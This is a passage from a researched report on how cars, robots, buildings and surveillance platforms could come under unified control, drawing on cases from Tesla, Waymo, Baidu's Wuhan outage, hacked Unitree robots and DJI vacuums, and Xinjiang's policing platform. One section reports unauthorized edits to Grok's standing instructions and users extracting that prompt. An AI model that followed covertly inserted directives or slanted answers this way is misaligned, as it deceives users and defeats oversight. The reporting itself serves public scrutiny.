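Musk's companies are the closest private example of unified control. Tesla makes cars, home batteries and a humanoid robot called Optimus. SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, which had more than 9,000 satellites at the end of 2025. In February 2026, SpaceX took over xAI, which owned Grok and the social network X.

Tesla has delivered more than 10 million cars, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. About 1.74 million customers subscribe to its Full Self-Driving software, which still needs a driver to pay attention. Tesla (2026) reported delivering another 486,532 cars in the third quarter of 2026.

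The driverless fleet is much smaller. In mid-November 2026 Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles registered in Texas and Waymo had 1,321, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), which adds that a registered car may not yet be carrying passengers. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that by late November the register included 1,107 Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seat cars without steering wheels or pedals, but riders had logged only 518 of them.

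Tesla therefore has broad power over millions of cars through updates, but can dispatch only about a thousand. It could send robotaxis to block a street now, but not customers' cars while they still need drivers, although a hostile update might disable those cars. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that Musk has suggested a network in which owners could add their driverless cars to the taxi service and take them out again. He gave no start date. Tesla could dispatch these cars for as long as their owners left them in the network.

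Tesla also has some influence over other companies' cars. Most North American manufacturers have adopted its charging standard, and their customers can use its Superchargers. A carmaker that owned the only fast charger on a long road could strand a rival's cars by refusing to charge them, without hacking them.

#### The "robot army"

On the October 2025 call, Musk said he would be uncomfortable building a "robot army" without a strong say in how it was run. Michigan Public's *Tesla shareholders approve Elon Musk's trillion-dollar pay package* (2025) reported that he wanted "not control, but strong influence". He told investors he wanted enough votes for this, but "not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane". He thought the right share was in the mid-20s per cent.

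Two weeks later, shareholders approved a pay package that could raise his share of the votes to 28.8%, with 75% in favour. He receives all of it only if Tesla meets targets over ten years that include selling a million robots and raising its market value above $8.5 trillion. Robyn Denholm, who chairs the board, said the package was less about pay than about voting influence. Tom DiNapoli, the comptroller of New York State, called it "pay for unchecked power".

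A 28.8% share would be well below a majority, but it would make Musk much harder to remove. If every shareholder voted and removing him took half the votes, his opponents would need about 70% of the shares he didn't own. With his current holding of nearly a fifth, they need a little over 62%. Many small shareholders don't vote at all, which gives a large block more influence.

These percentages affect whether shareholders can replace Musk, but they have little effect on what he can order as chief executive. He can approve an update without a shareholder vote. Employees could refuse to write it or warn the board, and the board could dismiss him, but most of these checks would be slower than the update.

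Tesla has built far fewer robots than the phrase "robot army" suggests. At its annual meeting in December 2026, Musk said he expected a useful Optimus robot at scale around the last quarter of 2027, but he didn't say how many exist now (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*). A year earlier, he had hoped to start production by the end of 2026. Tesla reports no revenue from the robots and is preparing a production line designed to make up to a million a year in the long run.

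The research firm Omdia estimated that companies worldwide shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with Chinese makers well ahead of Tesla. Factories had more than 4.6 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but most of those are arms bolted to the floor and are of little use for controlling a street.

Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that the robot's hands, durability and AI all present difficulties, and that XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same hurdles. Some roboticists think the human shape is itself a mistake. In CNN's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026), experts compare building humanoid robots to early carmakers building a mechanical horse. RJ Scaringe, the head of the carmaker Rivian, argues that people evolved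 their shape for reasons unrelated to factory work, but he also chairs a company that makes its own factory robots, so he isn't a neutral judge. Market forecasts range from Barclays' $200 billion by 2035 to Morgan Stanley's $5 trillion by 2050.

The doubts about humanoids matter more for Tesla's business than for whether machines could replace guards, since a robot with wheels and one arm could patrol a car park. Human-shaped robots would matter most to a controller who wanted to use existing buildings and tools made for people.

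#### "Groktimus" and the merger

Musk's companies have begun to combine their AI. *Musk's Macrohard Project Arises Amid Growing Legal Scrutiny* describes Digital Optimus, an agent meant to operate computers and do the work of entire software companies. Grok does the slower reasoning and sets the direction, while a Tesla system reacts quickly to what is on the screen.

In December 2026 Musk demonstrated a related system, "Groktimus", which played the video game Diablo IV in real time using only the screen image. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) reports that it used no robot hardware, and that press coverage raised the link to the merger talks and the need for technical verification. Playing a game is very different from controlling a robot, which can slip on a wet floor or drop a patient. The demonstration is better evidence that the two companies' software can work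 as one agent than that Optimus is nearly ready.

The companies are also discussing a merger. Reuters' *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026) values the combined company at about $3.5 trillion. Denholm said on 3 December that talks had progressed but that she couldn't guarantee an agreement. Holders of half of Tesla's outstanding shares would have to vote in favour. Musk has recused himself from the discussions, although SpaceX says a deal would need his approval.

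A merger between Tesla and SpaceX could change who can remove Musk. He said in 2025 that Tesla had looked for a way to give him shares with extra votes and found that a company can't create them once it is public. He already has voting control of SpaceX. If Tesla's shareholders received SpaceX stock and SpaceX kept its voting structure, he could gain the control over Tesla's robots that he had said he didn't want. Neither company has published terms for a merger.

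Starlink's satellites also give the group power over communications. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. The refusal may have been prudent, but a private citizen made a decision that governments usually make. Tesla's cars don't depend on the satellites because they normally connect through mobile networks and Wi-Fi.

### Alphabet and Baidu

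Alphabet probably owns more parts of the imaginary city than Musk does. It has Waymo's cars, the Gemini models, Android phones and Google's home devices, such as thermostats, cameras and speakers. In 2025 Google began replacing the old assistant in its home devices with Gemini, so one family of models now answers people at home and helps control some robots.

TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reported in September 2026 that Waymo had 200 million miles more driving experience than Tesla, whose robotaxis had driven one million miles without supervision. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo was deploying cars to 15 US cities and that the cars kept encountering situations they were not prepared to handle.

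Alphabet's businesses are less closely connected than their common ownership suggests. Waymo is a separate company with outside investors, and it relies on Uber in some cities. Its cars make driving decisions without approval from Gemini, Google's AI model. Google also supplies AI for robots that other companies build, including Boston Dynamics, which belongs to Hyundai. This separation offers less protection against Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold just over half of the shareholder votes. If they agreed to bring everything under one command, the other shareholders could not outvote them.

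Baidu offers a similar range of products in China, including Apollo Go robotaxis, Ernie language models and Xiaodu home devices. Apollo Go provided about 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, also controls most of his company's votes. Unlike Page and Brin, he works under a government that faces few legal obstacles when it demands a company's cooperation, so Baidu's control of its machines is more useful to the state than to him. Baidu also sells traffic-management systems to Chinese cities, where public agencies run them.

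### What AI controls in buildings

AI has directly controlled machinery in buildings for longer than it has driven taxis, though mostly pumps and fans. In 2016 an AI system from Google's company DeepMind began advising engineers on how to cool Google's data centres, and two years later it took over the controls. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the settings that would use the least energy within safety limits. It saved about 12% of the energy used for cooling at first and about 30% after some months, as it learned from more data.

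The local control system checked each instruction from DeepMind's AI against limits that the operators had set. The AI avoided actions whose predicted effects were uncertain, and staff could return to ordinary automatic control at any time. In a later trial with the equipment maker Trane, DeepMind used similar methods at two commercial sites and saved about 9% and 13%. The smaller savings suggest that ordinary buildings have less to gain than data centres, which have one owner, many sensors and very large bills.

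Commercial AI products now run heating and cooling in offices and shops. At 45 Broadway, an office tower in New York, software from the Canadian company BrainBox AI adjusted the heating and cooling every few minutes and cut their energy use by about 16%. Trane, which makes heating and cooling equipment, bought BrainBox in January 2025 and now also sells an AI that runs it. That gives Trane a way to control equipment in many unrelated landlords' buildings, though a landlord can usually disconnect the service and return to the old schedule.

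Many building control systems rank commands. In BACnet, a widely used language for building equipment, each command has a priority from 1 to 16, and the one with the lowest number takes effect. Fire and life safety come first, and a caretaker's manual setting normally has priority 8. If an AI sends a command at priority 14 to slow a fan, the caretaker can override it. However, the installer chooses the AI's priority and could set it above the caretaker's. Older versions of BACnet also don't check who sent a command, so the ranking protects against mistakes better than against intruders.

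Fire codes generally require that people can leave a building without a key, so a controller could keep the tenants' organiser out of the hall much more easily than it could lock her in. Lifts have a separate mode that firefighters operate with their own key. These safety rules also give someone other than the building's operator final control in an emergency.

Homes have fewer safeguards, partly because residents often give them up for a discount. During a heatwave in August 2022, the Colorado utility Xcel Energy locked about 22,000 customers' thermostats for several hours and controlled the temperature in their homes. This may have spared other customers a power cut. Those affected had joined a scheme that paid them to let the company reduce demand, and its terms allowed the company to lock their thermostats in an emergency.

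In 2019, tenants in New York sued a landlord who had installed locks that worked with a phone app, and won a settlement that gave them metal keys. A metal key leaves no record of when its owner comes home and can't be disabled by a software update.

AI is also beginning to connect buildings with the machines inside them. Lift makers such as KONE sell interfaces that let delivery robots call a lift and choose a floor, for example to carry towels up to a hotel room. The robot usually has permission to use only the lift. A single controller would need similar permissions for the locks, the heating and the cameras, which often come from different suppliers and may be 20 years old.

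### Districts planned around one operator

A new district avoids the problem of old equipment, because its planner can connect everything from the start. In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, an Alphabet company, won the right to plan Quayside, 12 acres of Toronto's waterfront. Its June 2019 plan included robots that would carry parcels through tunnels, kerbs that would change use during the day, and sensors in public places. The company also wanted a role in a surrounding area of about 190 acres.

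The dispute was mostly about data and who would govern the district. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as an adviser in 2018 because Sidewalk wouldn't guarantee that everyone who collected data there would anonymize it. In 2019 the *Globe and Mail* reported on an internal book from before the Toronto project, in which Sidewalk had imagined districts where it could levy property taxes and where people who stayed anonymous couldn't use the automated taxis. Sidewalk said the book came from early brainstorming and did not describe its proposal for Toronto.

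In October 2019, the public agency in charge of the waterfront confined the project to the original 12 acres and rejected the company's proposal for a data trust. Sidewalk withdrew in May 2020 and blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. It is hard to know how much the opposition contributed. Unlike Toronto, the imaginary city might lack a public landowner that could refuse such a project before anyone moved in.

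Toyota faced fewer obstacles at Woven City, which it opened in September 2025 on the site of one of its former factories near Mount Fuji. The company owns the land and treats the town as a test course. Vehicles communicate with the traffic lights, and robots deliver goods through underground passages. Toyota plans for about 360 residents in the first phase and about 2,000 eventually, starting with its own employees and their families.

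Woven City is quite close to the imaginary city in design, though tiny. Its residents volunteered and can move away, but for an employee, a complaint about the town is a complaint about both employer and landlord. Several outside companies run their own tests there, and the town is still subject to Japanese law and the local authorities. It may show whether one company can make all these systems work together, but not much about what would happen to people who never agreed to live there.

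### Pressures to join and to separate

As of December 2026, no single operator is known to command the cars, robots, locks and street cameras of an ordinary city. Control is already highly centralized within individual companies. One update can reach millions of Teslas, and the same engineers and chips serve Tesla's cars and robots. But different companies' systems are mostly controlled separately. Tesla controls few people's door locks, Waymo doesn't dispatch humanoid robots, and the companies that run lifts and heating rarely own robotaxis.

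Cost is the strongest reason to connect systems. A model that learns from cars may also be useful in robots, and a landlord would rather have one control panel than several. Energy policy is another reason, since the European Union requires automation in large non-residential buildings and will extend this to smaller ones by the end of 2029. Some founders also want more control over their machines, and some city officials want a single system to call on in an emergency.

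Other interests favour keeping these systems separate. Engineers keep safety systems apart so that one fault can't disable everything, and an insurer would rather not cover a million buildings that might all fail at once. Carmakers are reluctant to depend on a rival's software. Shareholders may object to paying for a merger that mainly helps the founder. Suppliers can also earn more by serving everybody. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), SpaceX's AI unit leases computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with Grok.

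Most of these interests would slow a merger or a shared control room, because somebody has to sign a contract. They would do less to slow AI agents that log in as their users do. A busy caretaker can give an agent the building's password without asking the insurer. If many caretakers do this, the company behind the agent may gain access to thousands of buildings without ever having planned to run them.

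## What happened when whole fleets failed or were taken over

When many machines depend on the same software, staff or network connection, one accident or security flaw can affect them all. In some past cases, all the machines stopped. In others, a stranger or the manufacturer turned out to have access that the owners hadn't known about.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports at 8:57 pm that driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Taipei Times (2026) reported that police counted more than 100 of these taxis in a preliminary investigation. A later Chinese column, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), puts the number at 80 to 100. Baidu had at least several hundred cars in the city, so many may have kept running.

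Passengers could open the doors, but some of the taxis had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026) describes a 26-year-old livestreamer who needed more than a dozen calls to reach customer service, which told him to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who found someone to drive the car to safety. He had been inside for nearly two hours. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another passenger told Chinese media the car's emergency button repeatedly cut him off. Police said nobody was hurt. Futurism's *Reality Brake Check*, which draws on reporting by *Wired*, links at least three crashes to the stoppage, including one in which a driver ran into the back of a stranded taxi.

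The police blamed a "system malfunction" and gave no details. In September 2026, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) noted that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed. But the number of cars that stopped indicates that they had something in common. If each of 1,000 cars had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down that evening, about one would have stopped, and the chance of 100 stopping would be practically zero.

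The column on 凤凰网科技 attributes the stoppage to a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers. It says the break triggered a "minimal risk" response, in which a car stops where it is if its system can't confirm that driving is safe. This is not an official finding, but it fits one passenger's report that customer service told him the network had failed. Stopping is sensible for one car on a quiet street, but much less so when 100 cars stop at once, some of them in a fast lane.

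If the column is right, someone could also disrupt a city easily by cutting the cars' connection, without taking control of them. According to the column, the final draft of China's new safety standard for automated driving requires a car's onboard system to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance. Cars built this way would be less vulnerable to saboteurs. They would also be somewhat harder for their own operator to paralyse by switching off a server, though an operator that controls the over-the-air updates could still change how they drive.

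Baidu suspended the Wuhan service the next day. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported that the authorities then stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars nationwide. Three agencies also met officials from the cities with driverless taxis and told local governments to review the taxis' safety. Some cities began issuing permits again after the review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Baidu's service returned to a few outlying districts of Wuhan in August. FintecDaily reported that people in one of those districts could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car.

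Baidu, which ran hundreds of cars in Wuhan, lost its permission to operate them there for about four months, so the state, at least, could correct the company. But passengers still don't know why their cars stopped, even though a transport official had promised to publish the findings. Dolphin Research's *BIDU (Trans)* (2026) summarises an August earnings call in which Baidu referred to "operational adjustments" in some Chinese cities and its own systematic review.

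### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Three months earlier, a fire at an electrical substation had cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Far more is known about what Waymo's cars did next, because the company eventually answered a regulator's questions.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. According to the timeline in Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), lights began to fail around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 3 pm the company began to return some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars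 sat at junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the blackout area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including stops for ordinary reasons such as a traffic jam. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and somebody had to fetch it after the rest. Several accounts, including a report by San Francisco's transport authority, the SFCTA, describe over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure seems to be the number of stops rather than cars.

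Nothing in Waymo's account suggests a software fault. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The weak point was that so many cars relied on the same 70 or so remote assistants. A shared staff can become overwhelmed quite suddenly. If each request takes a minute, 70 assistants can answer 70 requests a minute. At 60 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 80, the backlog grows by ten every minute, and after an hour a new request has about 600 others ahead of it and waits more than eight minutes. These rates are invented, but they show how a moderate increase in demand could immobilise cars that had been driving well all afternoon.

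The SFCTA reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire. Firefighters can ask Waymo to move a car remotely, but that evening one of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). First responders moved two cars themselves.

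It is unclear who decided to clear the streets. Waymo said it paused the service as officials were urging residents to stay at home. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned a Waymo chief executive to ask for the cars' immediate removal, according to an article on Lightsource. In either case, the city could only ask Waymo to remove the cars. Waymo then told its whole fleet in the area to pull over and park, and the cars returned to the depots in waves. A single controller could use an order of this kind to stop traffic for a worse reason.

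At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and listed its changes. It had sent the cars new software and added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights surge. It can also now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. But its representatives wouldn't tell the city's supervisors how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many extra staff it had hired, and they wouldn't commit to linking the cars to the city's notices about places to avoid. One supervisor, Bilal Mahmood, contrasted the dispatcher's wait with a state law that would require Waymo to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds from 1 July 2026. Waymo's cars were caught up in gridlock again on 4 July.

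### Machines that strangers could reach

In Wuhan and San Francisco, the operators were supposed to be in charge, but early in 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, found that he could command thousands of robot vacuum cleaners that he didn't own. He had written a program to steer his own vacuum, a Romo made by the Chinese drone company DJI, with a video-game controller. About 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries also responded to the program.

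Azdoufal told *The Verge* that he could steer the vacuums, watch and listen through their cameras and microphones, and see maps of the homes they cleaned. When one of its journalists gave him the serial number of a colleague's vacuum, he could tell that it was cleaning the living room and had 80% of its battery left. He reported the flaw and did no harm with it. DJI said it had already found the flaw itself and fixed it with automatic updates in February. But *The Verge* found that he could still reach thousands of machines shortly after the company had said the problem was solved.

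A robot vacuum cleaner is a weak tool of oppression, but it has a camera and a map, and it goes where street cameras can't. A controller who wanted to know when a tenants' organiser was at home would find access to her vacuum cleaner quite useful. Azdoufal got in on his own with the help of an AI coding assistant, and he wasn't even looking for other people's machines.

Robots made by Unitree, a Chinese company that sells robot dogs and humanoids, had more serious flaws. In the spring of 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Go1, an older robot dog, contained a remote-access service that its owners hadn't been told about. Someone with the key could see through the dog's cameras and control it. The researchers identified 1,919 dogs that had connected to the service at some point, including some on university networks. Unitree shut the connection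 down and said that hackers had illegally obtained the key to another company's service.

That September, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several newer Unitree models, including the G1 and H1 humanoids. It gave an attacker within wireless range full control of a robot's software, and that robot could then infect other Unitree robots nearby on its own. Unitree said it had completed most of the repairs and would send them out. The researchers demonstrated the attack, but there were no reports of anyone using it to take over a working fleet. Still, a city may not be safe just because many different people own its robots. If a hundred shopkeepers each bought the same guard robot, a single flaw could let an attacker take over all of them.

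### The maker's access after the sale

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested how much access manufacturers still have to electric buses after selling them. It took a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and an older one from the Dutch company VDL into a disused mine, where no outside signals could interfere with the test.

Ruter found that Yutong had direct digital access to its bus for software updates and diagnostics. This access included the system controlling the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. Yutong couldn't drive the bus remotely, and the cameras weren't connected to the internet. The VDL bus couldn't receive software over the air. Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused its access, and Yutong said it followed the law and used vehicle data for maintenance and improvement.

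The danger here is more limited than a hijacking, but it could affect many buses at once. A foreign government that could compel Yutong to cooperate might threaten to immobilise part of a city's public transport during a dispute. It could probably do this only once, because every customer would disconnect their buses afterwards.

Ruter said its staff could disconnect a bus by removing its SIM card. It also planned stricter purchasing rules and a way to delay incoming updates so that staff could inspect them first. However, DJI closed the hole in its vacuums with updates that owners didn't have to approve, and a waiting period would have left their homes exposed for longer. Inspecting updates also requires people who understand them, and households won't have such people, though a transport authority might.

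Sellers have used this kind of access deliberately in wartime. In 2022, Russian troops took about $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. When the machines turned up in Chechnya, the thieves found that someone had locked them remotely. Few people would object to that, but the lock would have worked equally well against a farmer who had paid for the tractor. The farmer would have had to rely on the seller's good faith and the courts for protection.

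### One edit to Grok

According to xAI, somebody edited Grok's standing instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The edit made Grok bring up "white genocide" without anyone having to hack it. People on X who had asked about subjects such as baseball got replies about South Africa. xAI said that the edit required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and broke company policy, but it didn't name the person responsible.

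It was the second such case in three months. In February, users who asked Grok to reveal its instructions found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company reversed it. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, require a review before employees changed them, and have staff monitor Grok around the clock.

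These edits were more political than anything that happened to the cars or vacuums. There is no public evidence that either edit was part of an attempt to gain power, and the one in May failed as propaganda because it was so clumsy that people laughed at Grok. If the instruction had applied only when someone asked about South Africa, users might have taken the response for the model's normal answer, and far fewer would have complained.

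In the imaginary city, a language model might decide whether a group may use a hall in the evening. One sentence added to its instructions could bar tenants' meetings from every hall in the city. Publishing the instructions would help residents find that sentence, if the operator published all of them promptly.

### Failures that people would not notice

None of these incidents is known to have been a bid for political power. Most came to light within hours or days, and the companies repaired many of the faults fairly quickly. This is reassuring about accidents, which tend to be conspicuous because people complain when a hundred cars stop on a ring road. It is less reassuring about deliberate misuse, which might look no different from the organiser's late car. Security flaws can also stay hidden for longer. Unitree had been selling the Go1 since 2021 when its flaw came to light, and nobody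 can rule out that someone with worse intentions got into DJI's vacuums before Azdoufal did.

A campaign against selected passengers could affect only a small share of a robotaxi fleet's rides. Apollo Go completed about a million fully driverless rides in the second quarter of 2026, while its Wuhan service was suspended, according to Dolphin Research's summary of the company's figures. That is roughly 11,000 a day. If an operator of that size delayed 100 chosen passengers every day, it would be interfering with fewer than 1% of its rides, and the effect on the average waiting time would probably be smaller than that of rain.

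The stoppage data that California collects wouldn't settle the matter either. Waymo told the regulator that it can't always be certain whether a stopped car needed help unless an expert reviews the stop by hand. An investigator looking for misuse would have the same difficulty with each delayed ride, so they would have to look for a pattern in who was delayed. That requires the passengers' names, which the operator has good privacy reasons to withhold. Even the number of stops was hard to get. Waymo claimed at a hearing on 9 January that its stoppage data was confidential, and when it released the San Francisco figures three weeks later, it said it was doing so voluntarily and only in this instance.

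## Government systems that watch, decide and act

Governments often already have information that identifies their critics, and some have connected it to officers who act on it. The best-documented case is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China that is home to most of the country's Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people. The platform combines records about residents, flags people as suspicious and sends officers to deal with them.

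### The platform in Xinjiang

Human Rights Watch (2018) published the first account of the platform. It then obtained a copy of the phone app that officers use and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) reports the results. The researchers had no password and never connected to the police servers, but they rebuilt many of the app's screens from its code. They could see which tasks officers received through the app, though not how the central system selected suspects.

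The platform draws on street cameras, checkpoints, parcel deliveries, electricity meters and "wifi sniffers", which record the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. Officials add what they learn on home visits, including people's blood type, religious status and height to the nearest centimetre.

Much of the flagging appears to follow simple if-then rules. At petrol stations, for example, equipment reads each car's number plate and drivers have to swipe their identity cards. If the driver isn't the registered owner, the platform alerts an officer, who must find out why and choose a reason, such as a loan or a sale, from a menu. The officer then records whether the case needs further investigation.

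| What the platform notices | What the app asks of the officer |
|---|---|
| A household uses an unusual amount of electricity | Find out whether the cause is new appliances, building work, farming, or tools with no domestic use |
| A phone, car or identity card disappears from the records | Find out why, and say whether the owner seems suspicious |
| Somebody stays abroad "too long" | Question the person or the family, and record any contacts abroad |
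| Somebody gets a new phone number | Question that person's relatives, and record their bank, car and family details |
| A person on a watch list passes a checkpoint | Collect information, hold the person for questioning, or arrest them at once |

The app also lists 36 types of people for special attention. Some are religious, such as unofficial imams and people who went on pilgrimage to Mecca without permission. Others include people who have stopped using a smartphone, seldom use their front door, or skip Communist Party events. The app treats 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Most of this behaviour is legal in China.

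The checkpoints let the platform restrict people without imprisoning them. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim could move freely for a week after police released him from detention. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and officers took him to a police station. They told him to keep away from public places and said the list changed every day. Nobody had warned him, and he had no way to appeal.

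### One week in June 2017

In 2019 ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, published leaked Chinese government documents known as the China Cables. According to one document, the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious persons" in a single week in June 2017. Officers sent 15,683 of them to camps and formally arrested another 706, together about two thirds of the list.

The document also explains what happened to some of the rest. Officers couldn't find some, and others were using a dead person's identity card. Students and government officials were "difficult to handle". These people escaped because of practical obstacles, not because an officer had investigated them and found them harmless. According to ICIJ, the documents called for detention in almost every case unless officers could rule out suspicion.

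If every week had been like that one, the camps would have taken in about 815,000 people in a year. One week is a poor basis for an estimate, but the result is close to outside estimates of up to a million detainees, cited by Human Rights Watch. The Chinese embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news", but the specialists ICIJ consulted judged them authentic. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) describes a separate leaked list of more than 2,000 people whom the platform had picked out. South China Morning Post's *China’s big data policing platform ‘arbitrarily’ targets Uygurs in Xinjiang* reports that the reasons for detaining people included being "born after the 1980s" and having "complex social ties".

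### How much the officers decided

James Mulvenon, an expert on Chinese classified documents who examined the China Cables, told ICIJ that the platform substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgement. Kang (2025) describes a larger role for people in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*, an Associated Press investigation. In Kang's account, administrators questioned residents, calculated risk scores and decided whom to detain. The scores were often out of 100 and simple enough to work out by hand, with points deducted for having a beard, being aged 15 to 55, or just being Uyghur.

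The officers' own position helps reconcile the two accounts. In principle they could disagree with the platform, but their superiors told them that "computers cannot lie". The app scored their performance, and during the campaign the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal. Kang reports that a young policeman who had forced many people into the camps was later flagged and taken away himself.

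The platform did not save much labour. Xinjiang recruited nearly 100,000 police officers and sent 200,000 officials from other bodies to visit people at home, or one watcher for every 43 Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The Stasi had one for every 60 East Germans. The comparison is rough, because the visiting officials had other duties and the platform also covered Han Chinese residents. But it suggests that the ruler still needed a great many watchers, and that the platform's main effect on them was to give them less discretion.

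### Did the platform cause the repression?

China's government decided to crack down in Xinjiang before the police had the platform. In 2014 a bomb exploded at a railway station in the region's capital hours after a visit by Xi Jinping, China's leader, who demanded a crackdown. The police signed contracts with Landasoft, the company behind the software, in autumn 2015, and the mass detentions began in late 2016. Former officers and administrators told Kang that officials set arrest quotas. With a quota to fill, the police would probably have detained many people regardless of the software's output.

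But the platform affected who was taken. Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist at a military hospital, was sent to a camp because it flagged her for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss thought this was a mistake until he checked the list and saw her name. Without software that linked travel records to police files, she might never have come to the authorities' attention. Landasoft's engineers also once had to rush to fix a bug so that hundreds of people wrongly classed as high-risk could go free. A few programmers therefore had a good deal of influence over other people's liberty.

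The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it uses surveillance to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity" and does not target any ethnic group. Riots in 2009 did kill nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese, and Uyghur attackers killed dozens more from 2013. In 2019 the Chinese embassy in London said Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist incident. Even if that is true, it is weak evidence that the platform is accurate, since locking up a large part of a population will prevent some attacks however the police choose whom to detain. Human Rights Watch found that many, if not most, of the behaviours the platform watches for have no clear connection with terrorism.

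Senior party officials can overrule the platform or change its rules. Residents can't find out what data it holds about them, and Chinese courts are not independent enough to make the police tell them.

### After the camps

The authorities wound down the most visible camps around 2019 and 2020. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026) describes this as a change of tactics, from open internment to forced labour spread through the ordinary economy. The platform still processes data on the region's people.

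Kondi also found a small, inexpensive system that links surveillance to doors. In October 2024 a vocational school in Xinjiang signed a contract worth about $113,000 for a "smart campus". It specifies 15 face-recognition devices to control access, ten at building entrances and five at the cafeteria. Each can hold 50,000 faces and identify one in under 0.2 seconds. If a student breaks the curfew, the system sends staff an alert with a photograph. The contract doesn't show how staff actually use the system.

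Stopping people from travelling is still expensive elsewhere in China, because officers do the work. Kang describes a farming family in Jiangsu, in the east, who have spent 16 years contesting the seizure of their land. The police receive their train bookings, hotel reservations and phone messages. The family have tried to reach Beijing about 20 times in recent years, and masked men have seized them, often before they set off. According to a charge sheet, stopping their petitions cost about $37,000. A single controller could do part of this job for almost nothing by blocking every driverless car from taking them to the station.

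### From traffic lights to health codes

City Brain began with a much more popular aim, managing traffic. The city of Hangzhou and the technology company Alibaba started using the AI system in 2016. It uses cameras and other sensors to estimate where queues are forming, then changes the timing of traffic lights. It can also turn a series of lights green for an ambulance. By Alibaba's own figures, traffic in a trial district moved about 15% faster and ambulances reached emergencies in half the time. Hangzhou was also restricting car use and building metro lines, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement across the city came from the software.

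City Brain acts on infrastructure without an officer approving each change, something the Xinjiang platform rarely does. The traffic police can take back control of the lights, and a red light delays a driver by only a minute. There is no good evidence that Hangzhou built the system to repress anyone. Its managers later added other services, such as parking and hospital payments, so one operations centre came to oversee much of the city's daily life.

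China's health codes also started in Hangzhou, in February 2020. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red code according to their risk of carrying Covid-19, and guards at stations, shops and housing estates checked it. The government introduced the codes in response to a real epidemic, and they probably let many healthy people move about sooner than a general lockdown would have.

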